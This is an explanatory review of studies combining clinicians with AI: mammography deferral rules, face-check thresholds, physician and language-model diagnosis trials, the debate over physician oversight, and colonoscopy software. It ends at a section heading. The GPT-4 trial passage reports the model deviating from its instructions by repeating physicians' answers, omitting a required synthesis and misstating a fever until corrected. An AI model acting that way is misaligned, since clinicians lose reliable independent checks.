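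The test favoured the rule in one respect, because it included only cancers that the screening programme had found. If the software cleared a scan with a cancer that both original readers had missed, the error did not count. The study covered a single reader's decision before the consensus conference, so it doesn't show that referral beats the full double-reading process. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

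PRAIM, the large German study described earlier, used this approach in clinics, but radiologists still read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had automatically cleared the 57% of scans it tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. In the AI-supported group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged as normal and found 20 cancers among them. Automatic clearance would have spared nearly all of these women an unnecessary recall but missed the 20 cancers.

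Researchers have since tried a similar approach on other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which cites CoDoC, describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the software was better at recognising early scarring, a difference that deferral can use.

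### The middle band of face checks

Passport offices can use two thresholds in the same way. Software accepts pairs of photographs with high similarity scores, rejects those with low scores and leaves the rest to a person. A study involving David White, a psychologist who has worked with the Australian Passport Office, identified a middle band in which human judgement can improve accuracy. According to Biometric Update's *Hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop*, only about 2% to 2.5% of checks fell within this band in the most recent test. Australia was issuing 12,000 passports a day at the time, so at one check per passport, people would have judged 240 to 300 pairs a day.

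This helps only if people are more accurate than the software within the band, but passport officers are on average no better at matching faces than untrained people. White therefore recommends choosing adjudicators for their natural ability, which seems to depend little on training. The selective rule described earlier for averaging people's judgments with those of face algorithms also depends on choosing the right people.

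### Hard cases, drifting thresholds and missing records

The retrospective studies assume that clinicians would judge a referred case as they did when they read every case. But a radiologist who sees only difficult scans may tire sooner, or become more inclined to recall women because she expects more cancers. Leibig and colleagues' rule partly addresses the second concern by removing both the clearly normal scans and the most suspicious ones, so cancer is about as common among the referred scans as in the whole programme. A rule that removed only normal scans would leave a higher proportion of cancers.

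Deferral can also reduce errors even if clinicians become somewhat less accurate on the cases referred to them. In the three-band example, Team A made 30 errors on the middle band and 66 on all the X-rays. The rule would still produce fewer errors than the team reading everything, as long as the team made fewer than 49 errors on the referred X-rays. Dvijotham and colleagues and Leibig's team both acknowledge that only a prospective study can show how much accuracy changes in practice. Google DeepMind (2023) likewise described CoDoC's tests as using "hypothetical medical settings".

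Deferral, like the sorting in MASAI, would also cut reading time by less than it cuts the number of readings. In PRAIM, scans tagged normal took an average of 39 seconds to read, and the others took 67. At those speeds, clearing 57% of scans would save only about 43% of reading time, even if the remaining scans took no longer than before.

A threshold can also stop working when equipment changes. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a classifier tested on 55,916 Scottish screening examinations. The manufacturer's preset threshold would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Even with a new threshold that the manufacturer set for the site, the classifier's recall rate roughly tripled after a mammography machine received a software upgrade. The classifier had not changed, and the upgrade did not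 make the human reader less accurate. A deferral rule based on those scores would have started sending different scans to radiologists.

Hospitals can monitor scores and reset the thresholds, but they need data to do so. Dvijotham and colleagues report that 40 cases from a new American site were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the clinicians and the classifier there. The Scottish team gave the manufacturer more than 16,000 examinations, including 200 with confirmed cancers, and warns that many centres would struggle to collect enough data.

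Clinicians' behaviour also changes. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does not cover such changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that updates the rule as cases arrive, and in tests it learned to send images to the more suitable experts. But those experts were simulated from people's labels for everyday pictures, with extra errors added, so the method still needs testing on clinicians.

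Missing records can bias a rule before it is used. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans in some score band but recorded radiologists' independent decisions for only 40 easy ones. The radiologists were wrong on 2 of those 40, or 5%, and would have been wrong on 18 of the other 60, so their true error rate is 20%. A rule based on the 5% figure would send such scans to them even if the classifier were wrong only 12% of the time. The problem can get worse once the rule is running, because radiologists no longer read the scans that the classifier clears. The hospital could send them a random sample of those scans to check whether the rule still makes sense.

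Researchers are also trying to train deferral systems on fewer human decisions, as in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025). Tests of *DeferredSeg* (2026), a system that refers parts of a medical image to experts, used simulated experts and existing annotations in place of clinicians. This makes experiments cheaper, but simulated experts cannot get tired or change how they read images.

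### Asking for information instead of an answer

Deferral uses only one answer per case, so it can waste information. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely conditions. The machine has the patient's vital signs, which narrow the possibilities to two, and the doctor knows the patient's history, which narrows them to a different two. Together, the vital signs and history identify the condition, but either alone leaves a guess between two. A deferral rule that uses only the vital signs therefore leads to the right diagnosis half the time, whether it chooses the machine or the doctor. If the doctor entered the history into the system, the diagnosis would always be right.

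An alternative, learning to ask, trains one model that works alone and another that also uses the doctor's input. The system requests that input when doing so should reduce the expected error by more than a set amount. If doctors have time for only 20% of cases, the system selects the 20% in which their input should help most.

The researchers tested learning to ask on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled by at least three physicians. It did no better than deferral when the input was a simulated physician's verdict of healthy or not, but its accuracy was up to about 5% higher when the input was the share of physicians who reported each of four conditions. The system achieved that gain when it requested input on about 90% of the X-rays, so it would save little work. The richer input also pooled several physicians' opinions, which probably explains part of the improvement.

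### Narrowing the choices

A machine can also rule out unlikely diagnoses and leave the final choice to a doctor. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe how to build such a shortlist, known as a prediction set, so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%:

1. Run the classifier on past cases with known diagnoses. For each case, subtract the probability it gave the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the classifier was badly wrong.
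2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and find the cut-off that covers the chosen share of cases. With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, this is the 90th result. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is no more than 0.85. These are the diagnoses with a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives a skin lesion probabilities of 50%, 28%, 17% and 5% for four diagnoses, the doctor chooses from a set containing the first three. In the version by Straitouri and colleagues that Paat and Shen build on, she must choose from the set, so she doesn't have to decide when to trust the classifier. But she will be wrong whenever the set leaves out the correct diagnosis. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone and 85% of the time when the set contains the correct diagnosis. Sets that contain it 90% of the time would raise her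 accuracy to 76.5%, but they would lower her accuracy if she were already right 80% of the time alone.

The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all patients, so coverage may be much lower for a rare disease. It also assumes that new patients resemble the past cases, and a change of equipment could make that false. Campagner and colleagues, who treat prediction sets as a kind of deferral, report that De Toni and colleagues proved that achieving complementarity with such sets is computationally infeasible in general. Practical methods therefore rely on approximations.

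Paat and Shen extend the method to several experts. Their algorithm uses each expert's past mistakes to choose whose answers to combine for a given image, and leaves out anyone whose first answer is outside the prediction set. In simulations with people's labels for everyday photographs, this was more accurate than choosing experts at random. Prediction sets are most useful when there are many possible diagnoses. For a yes-or-no question, the set contains either one answer, which leaves the person no choice, or both, which defers the whole decision to her.

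## Physicians and language models diagnosing written cases

The classifiers described so far choose from a short list of answers. A physician who reads a patient's history has to name the disease without such a list, and one standard medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, can answer the same open question. Researchers have therefore given physicians and models the same written cases (vignettes) and tried different ways of combining their answers. Pooling separate diagnoses from a physician and a model gave better results than either alone. Physicians who consulted a model before answering often improved, but they did not clearly outperform the model.

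### Turning free text into votes

Zöller and colleagues pooled 40,762 answers from physicians on 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit cases for one another to solve. Each case gives symptoms, medical records and test results. More than half of the physicians were residents, who were about as accurate as their seniors. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses in order, and physicians could give one diagnosis or a ranked list.

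A computer can't count votes if one doctor writes "heart attack" and another writes "myocardial infarction". The researchers therefore converted every answer to a code in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that stores the synonyms for each condition under one code:

1. A program standardised the wording, for example by changing British spellings to American ones and plurals to singulars.
2. It looked for a SNOMED CT entry with exactly the same words. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'.
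3. It turned each remaining phrase into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then chose the entry with the most similar numbers. This matched "HIV disease" to "HIV infection", for instance.

When the researchers tried the numerical method on phrases that already had an exact match, it chose the same code as the exact match 99.4% of the time. It may be less reliable on phrases without an exact match, since their wording was further from any entry.

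The program then gave each diagnosis a score from every list that included it:

score = weight of the person or model × 1/rank

A first choice therefore counts twice as much as a second choice and three times as much as a third. Suppose a physician and two models assess a woman who has become breathless after a long flight. The physician has a weight of 1.0, model A 1.2 and model B 0.8:

| Diagnosis | Physician | Model A | Model B | Total |
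|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1st: 1.0 | 3rd: 0.4 | 2nd: 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Pneumonia | 2nd: 0.5 | 1st: 1.2 | Not listed | 1.7 |
| Heart failure | Not listed | 2nd: 0.6 | 1st: 0.8 | 1.4 |

Pulmonary embolism comes first in the pooled list, although neither model ranked it first. If both models had left it out, it would have scored 1.0 and come third, so a doctor who checked the pooled list would still have seen it.

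The weights depend on past accuracy. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, which rises with each practice case they get right:

increase in weight = own score × (n − sum of all members' scores) / n

Here n is the number of members, and in the simplest version a member scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only the physician in a group of three is right, her weight rises by two-thirds. If all three are right, no weight changes. Members therefore gain weight by being right when others are wrong, whereas the weights that Wolf and colleagues gave radiologists depended only on each radiologist's own accuracy.

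Many physicians had solved only a few cases, so the researchers gave all physicians the same weight. They used a fifth of the cases to set the weights, tested them on the rest and repeated this with different splits. Hybrid groups generally outperformed individual physicians and models even when every member had equal weight, so a hospital without good records of past accuracy could still use the method.

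### What physicians add to the pool

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and a pool of all five outperformed 85% of the physicians. Even so, adding one physician improved the results of every model. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

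Physicians helped because they knew some of the diagnoses that the models missed. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and usually put it first. So a physician named the correct diagnosis when a given model had missed it in at least a tenth of all cases.

The errors were still far from independent. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. The two figures would have been about equal if the errors had been unrelated, so cases that the models missed tended to be harder for physicians too. Groups of five physicians named the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases a model missed. The groups missed 22% of all cases, and the models named the correct diagnosis in 17% to 32% of those.

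Models also tended to agree with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. If two models make the same mistake, they can outvote a physician who is right. When a physician and a model are both wrong, they usually name different diseases, so neither wrong answer gains much support.

A ranked list can hold more than one opinion, which probably partly explains the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that pooling helps only when judges are similarly accurate. A physician can add a diagnosis without removing the model's first choice, as with the pulmonary embolism that came third. The weights also limit how often less accurate members can outvote a better one.

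The researchers assembled the groups afterwards from recorded answers, as in most of the pooling studies described earlier. No physician worked with a model or saw a pooled list, so we don't know how often physicians would have accepted the list's first choice. The researchers excluded cases with images, and the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very rare diseases and routine complaints. The researchers regard the gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. All five models are now well out of date, and the best of them already gained the least from adding a physician.

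Pooling several physicians' opinions for every patient would also be expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for another physician's opinion only if the first physician disagrees with the models or is unsure, much as Wolf and colleagues suggested for mammograms. Where physicians are scarce, less qualified staff might be able to help, since groups of medical students and models outperformed individual physicians and some groups of physicians.

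### Physicians with access to GPT-4

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use only conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, while the others could also use the language model GPT-4 as they saw fit. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

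Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians who used only conventional resources. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) gives the adjusted effect of access to GPT-4 as 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, which is twice the upper limit of that interval.

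Unfamiliarity with the software may explain some of this. About a third of the participants had never used generative AI, and the wording of a question can affect the answer. The researchers wrote the instructions when they tested GPT-4 alone. The trial therefore shows that access to a good model isn't enough to bring physicians up to its level, but it doesn't show how well they could do if they used it better.

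### Should the physician or the model go first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve on that result using the same six cases and scoring method. Without retraining GPT-4, they gave it detailed instructions for working with a physician, and they randomly assigned 70 physicians to one of two procedures.

In the physician-first group, 43 physicians wrote their answers using conventional resources, then pasted the case and those answers into the system. GPT-4 gave its own diagnoses and next steps, then wrote a table that combined both sets of diagnoses, showed whether the physician, the model or both had proposed each one, and commented on the evidence. The physicians could discuss the case with GPT-4 before keeping or revising their answers.

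In the model-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and saw GPT-4's analysis before writing anything. They could then ask for the synthesis.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then GPT-4 | 82% |
| GPT-4 first, then physician | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Both procedures clearly improved on conventional resources, but neither group outperformed GPT-4 alone, so the result is augmentation without complementarity. The differences between the bottom three rows could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points between the two procedures, not 3. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only 30 responses, five for each case. It is also slightly uncertain because GPT-4 proposed seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted the first three.

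The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most directly affect a patient's care. The model-first group scored about 9 points higher on these than the physician-first group. After consulting GPT-4, physicians in the physician-first group improved their answers in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Most of the overall benefit came from avoiding very low scores.

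Physicians who see the model's answer first may simply follow it, a tendency called anchoring. This helps only when the model is right, as GPT-4 usually was on these cases.

The physicians' answers influenced GPT-4 in turn, although it had instructions to ignore them when forming its own view. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% when it had not. A physician may take this agreement as independent confirmation when GPT-4 has partly repeated her opinion. A hospital could prevent this by running the model on the case alone and showing it the physician's answer only afterwards.

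GPT-4 also left out the synthesis it was instructed to write in 10% of physician-first cases. In one case, it described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever, and withdrew the claim only when the physician objected. Physicians who entered the same case could get different diagnoses.

Everett and colleagues attribute the better results to the new procedures, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in 2024. That is plausible, but no group in their trial used the ordinary version of ChatGPT, so the comparison is between separate trials with different physicians. Only 8% of the new participants had never used generative AI, so some of the improvement may come from physicians' greater experience with such tools.

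### A model that listens to the consultation

In a written case, somebody has already selected the facts, but in an ordinary consultation the physician has to decide what to ask. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to an ordinary consultation by having 13 family physicians in Madrid interview simulated patients aloud. Each physician saw 20 patients, drawn from a set of 40 difficult cases.

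A version of GPT-4o simulated the patients. It answered questions and reported the results of simple examinations, but refused requests for scans or laboratory tests. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the physician had an AI assistant that transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The assistant also used GPT-4o models, along with more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. Its maker, Medsys AI, employed one of the researchers.

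The physician submitted up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the correct diagnosis was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 23 percentage points. The correct diagnosis came first in 47.8% of consultations without the assistant and 57.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

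Physicians with the assistant had 1.24 times the assistant's odds of including the correct diagnosis, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval, 0.45 to 3.44, is compatible with physicians greatly improving the assistant's accuracy or greatly reducing it. Even the assistant alone still depended on the physician, because its only input was the physician's questions and the patient's replies. Whether it could have taken the history itself remains untested.

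The trial also provides an unusually good check on automation bias, because the assistant ran unseen in the consultations where physicians had no help. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and physicians who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). If the researchers had looked only at the assisted consultations, they might have attributed all 29 errors to the assistant. The difference between the two rates could be due to automation bias, but it could also be due to chance.

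The researchers did not calculate how often physicians were right when the assistant's suggestion was wrong, but other counts in the paper give an upper limit. Physicians with the assistant put the correct diagnosis first in 79 consultations, and in 73 of these they agreed with a correct suggestion. They were therefore right in at most 6 of the 51 consultations with a wrong suggestion. For physicians without the assistant, the same subtraction gives at most 14 of 47. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing the suggestion made physicians miss some correct diagnoses that pooling would have preserved.

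The assistant appeared to help most with difficult cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. But the researchers defined a case as hard if physicians without the assistant had done badly on it, and each case had only about three such consultations, so chance could have exaggerated the gain on hard cases. The same problem affects the finding that weaker physicians gained more. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of radiologists.

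Physicians without the assistant also couldn't look anything up, which they might do in a real clinic, so the assistant's benefit would probably be smaller in practice. Because GPT-4o models both simulated the patients and ran the assistant, the simulated patients may have described their symptoms in ways that suited the assistant better than real patients' descriptions would.

### Thousands of studies, few useful comparisons

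Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Very few compare clinicians who use a model with clinicians who don't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for such comparisons up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria.

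Only two of the ten studies could be combined to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is far too wide to show whether the model helped. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together gave a clearer result, an average gain of 4.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1).

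That interval describes the average effect across studies. Wang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the result of another similar study might fall. It runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. With only two studies, we can't say much about how the effect varies between settings. Clinicians using a model did not always outperform the model alone in the studies that tested both.

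Their review also found that models improved the quality of clinical documents overall, but that 26% to 36% of the documents contained factual errors, depending on the study.

Some of the variation between trials may come from how physicians use the model. Cusacovich and colleagues describe a later trial by Goh's team in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care. They also cite evidence that physicians gain more from a language model when they are trained to use it. Like the procedures that Everett and colleagues designed, this training changes what physicians do without changing the model.

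### Does physician oversight lower accuracy?

The trials have led to a dispute over whether physicians should check a model's answers. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in *JAMA*. They argue that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect physician oversight to worsen the AI's performance.

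epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence. It includes the 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%. In another comparison, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. The essay also relies on the analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combining people with a machine tended to lower performance when the machine was the better of the two. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians.

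Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check their claims carefully, but they don't make the trial results wrong.

Their argument is stronger against the usual form of oversight, in which a physician sees the model's answer and may overrule it, than against hybrids in general. Zöller and colleagues found that adding a physician improved every model, including those that were more accurate than most physicians. The poor results in 2024 therefore don't show that the physicians had nothing to contribute. They may have known things that GPT-4 missed but lost more by rejecting or failing to use its correct answers.

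The better the model, the less any way of combining it with a physician can improve accuracy. Suppose a model misses the diagnosis in 40 of 100 cases and a physician knows it in 35% of those, so she could correct 14. If a newer model misses only five and she knows the diagnosis in 20% of those, she could correct one. If she also overruled the newer model's correct answer in 2% of the other 95 cases, she would introduce about two errors and do more harm than good. The accuracy case for oversight therefore depends on whether physicians can recognise the model's rare mistakes, and we can't infer that from the 30% to 38% figure, which comes from older models.

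Physicians' organisations have defended a continued role for doctors. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In the autumn, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, 2026). His claim is narrower than the one in *JAMA*, because a second opinion would still leave a physician involved.

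### What written cases leave out

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in healthcare, accepts much of the argument. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler quote him as agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors if given carefully selected facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He objects that patients don't arrive with the facts already selected, and usually don't know which details matter.

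Wachter cites a 2026 Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which models diagnosed cases much less accurately from descriptions by members of the public than from the written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness. If a case mentioned the worst headache of a person's life, for instance, a participant might tell the model only that it was a bad headache. A patient with that headache would be less likely to understate it. This is a fair criticism, but a real patient might still leave out a symptom that seemed unrelated unless the model asked about it.

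Some models are good at questioning patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to AMIE, a Google system that used text chat to interview actors playing patients. Specialists approved of how it drew out the patient's main complaint in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for physicians, and it also did better on past illnesses and medicines. Ba Srada and colleagues note that the physicians weren't used to consulting by text. The comparison shows that a model can take a history, but physicians might have done better in person or by video.

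A physical examination is harder to replace. In the Madrid experiment, the simulated patient reported examination findings in words, so neither the physician nor the assistant had to feel an abdomen or notice that someone looked unwell. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed these skills in their written cases and did not test them. They add that models may have an advantage on written cases because training text often includes similar ones.

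*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an editorial in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, compares these studies to medical licensing examinations, which isolate reasoning from the rest of a doctor's work. For a person or a model, a high score is good evidence of the ability tested but weaker evidence of the ability to do the whole job.

Wachter also compares physicians to doormen, whose contributions besides opening the door may become apparent only after an automatic door has replaced them. He expects patients to keep valuing what physicians provide besides diagnosis and treatment choices. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, while doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those errors a model would avoid or how many new ones it would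 make.

Responsibility is a separate problem. As epocrates notes, insurers currently have no category for paying for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability law assume that a person supervises. Unless these rules change, the practical question in many clinics is how to make a supervised model as accurate as possible.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with efforts to improve the quality of care. The main uncertainty is whether better answers lead to better health. A correct diagnosis helps little if the patient can't get the test or doesn't take the medicine. None of the trials described above measured what happened to patients afterwards.

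### Evidence from real patients

Studies of real patients give some support to both sides. Ba Srada and colleagues searched for studies of AI in remote consultations up to August 2026 and found six. The randomised experiments among them used simulated or prepared cases, and the evidence from real patients came from records of past care.

The largest study covered 102,059 virtual consultations in primary care. The clinician's final diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84.2% of consultations and ranked first in 60.9%. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The clinicians saw the list before they decided, so they may have followed it when it was wrong.

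The more direct comparison covers 461 urgent-care visits. Each patient first answered an AI system's questions in an online chat, and the system recommended what to do. A physician then saw the patient by video or text and also made a recommendation. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The AI's recommendation was better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%. The AI more often identified warning signs and followed guidelines, while physicians were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to an emergency department.

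Emanuel and Baker-Butler treat this as evidence that AI outperforms a physician who has access to its advice, even with real patients. But Ba Srada and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the physicians looked at the AI's recommendations. If they didn't, the study compared AI with unaided physicians and provides little evidence about oversight. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, which could have influenced their ratings.

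The study also left out visits in which the AI had low confidence. A deferral rule would send those patients to a physician, so the results fit a system in which the AI handles the cases it is confident about and physicians handle the rest. Even among the confident cases, physicians made the better recommendation in about 52 of the 461 visits. Always choosing the better recommendation would therefore have beaten the AI alone, but a clinic would need to know which one was better before it saw the outcome.

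## Polyp detection software and doctors' skill without it

A doctor who works with software needs her own judgement to catch its mistakes, but relying on the software may weaken that judgement. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced polyp detection software. In examinations without the software, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study could not establish that the software caused the fall, and a Norwegian trial published in 2026 found no lasting loss of skill.

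### Boxes on a live video

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. She looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the main type that can turn into cancer. The software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor decides whether each marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it.

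The software's output is advice, but it appears during the doctor's first look, so there is no record of what she would have found alone. The software can also mark only what the camera shows, so it can't mark a polyp behind a fold if she doesn't look there.

The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. The rate does not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the other patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. It also leaves out every adenoma after the first in each patient, so a doctor who finds one adenoma in each of 40 patients out of 100 has the same rate as a doctor who finds three in each.

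Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, describe two measures that help to fill these gaps. They are the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the miss rate, which is calculated from studies where each patient has two colonoscopies. If the first examinations find 65 adenomas and the second find another 35, the miss rate is 35%. All three measures count a tiny adenoma the same as a large one, and they leave out sessile serrated lesions, another type of polyp that can become cancerous.

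### More adenomas, but few advanced ones

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) reviewed the evidence from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*:

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
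| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Adenoma miss rate | 35% | 16% |
| Colonoscopies that found a non-neoplastic polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |

Only about one in 22 of the extra adenomas that doctors found with the software was advanced, the type most likely to become cancer. Doctors also found more non-neoplastic polyps, which have little potential to become cancer, so removing them brings little benefit.

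Some trials found no benefit. In a Spanish trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without it, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*. The adenoma detection rate did not differ either.

No trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, so ESGE relied on a simulation. It estimated that for every 10,000 patients, over ten years, the software would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths, while 635 more patients would need follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 extra patients for each cancer prevented.

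Experts disagree about whether the software is worthwhile. ESGE's panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of it. A *BMJ* panel recommended against it, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation, according to The Hospitalist (2025).

Results have often been worse in routine use than in trials. Patel, Mori and colleagues (2024) pooled non-randomised studies in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* and found no improvement in detection. According to MDedge, the researchers suggest that doctors in trials feel pressure to show that the software works. But in non-randomised studies, the patients examined with the software may also have differed from those examined without it.

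A large American study avoided much of that problem by randomly choosing which Veterans Health Administration facilities received the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 facilities that received it with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The software can therefore increase detection in ordinary practice. However, GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that doctors did not find more serrated lesions and that the researchers had no data on advanced adenomas.

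### The Polish study

The four Polish centres, which were taking part in a randomised trial of the software, introduced it in November and December 2021. It then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues used past records to compare unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

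The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found adenomas or cancers in 226 of 795 patients before the introduction and 145 of 648 afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 (p = 0.0089). It fell at every centre, but by very different amounts:

| | Before | After |
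|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The five female doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers had no explanation for the difference between the two groups.

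Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). If they were missing more adenomas, the extra ones they missed were probably mostly less dangerous, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

### Did the software cause the fall?

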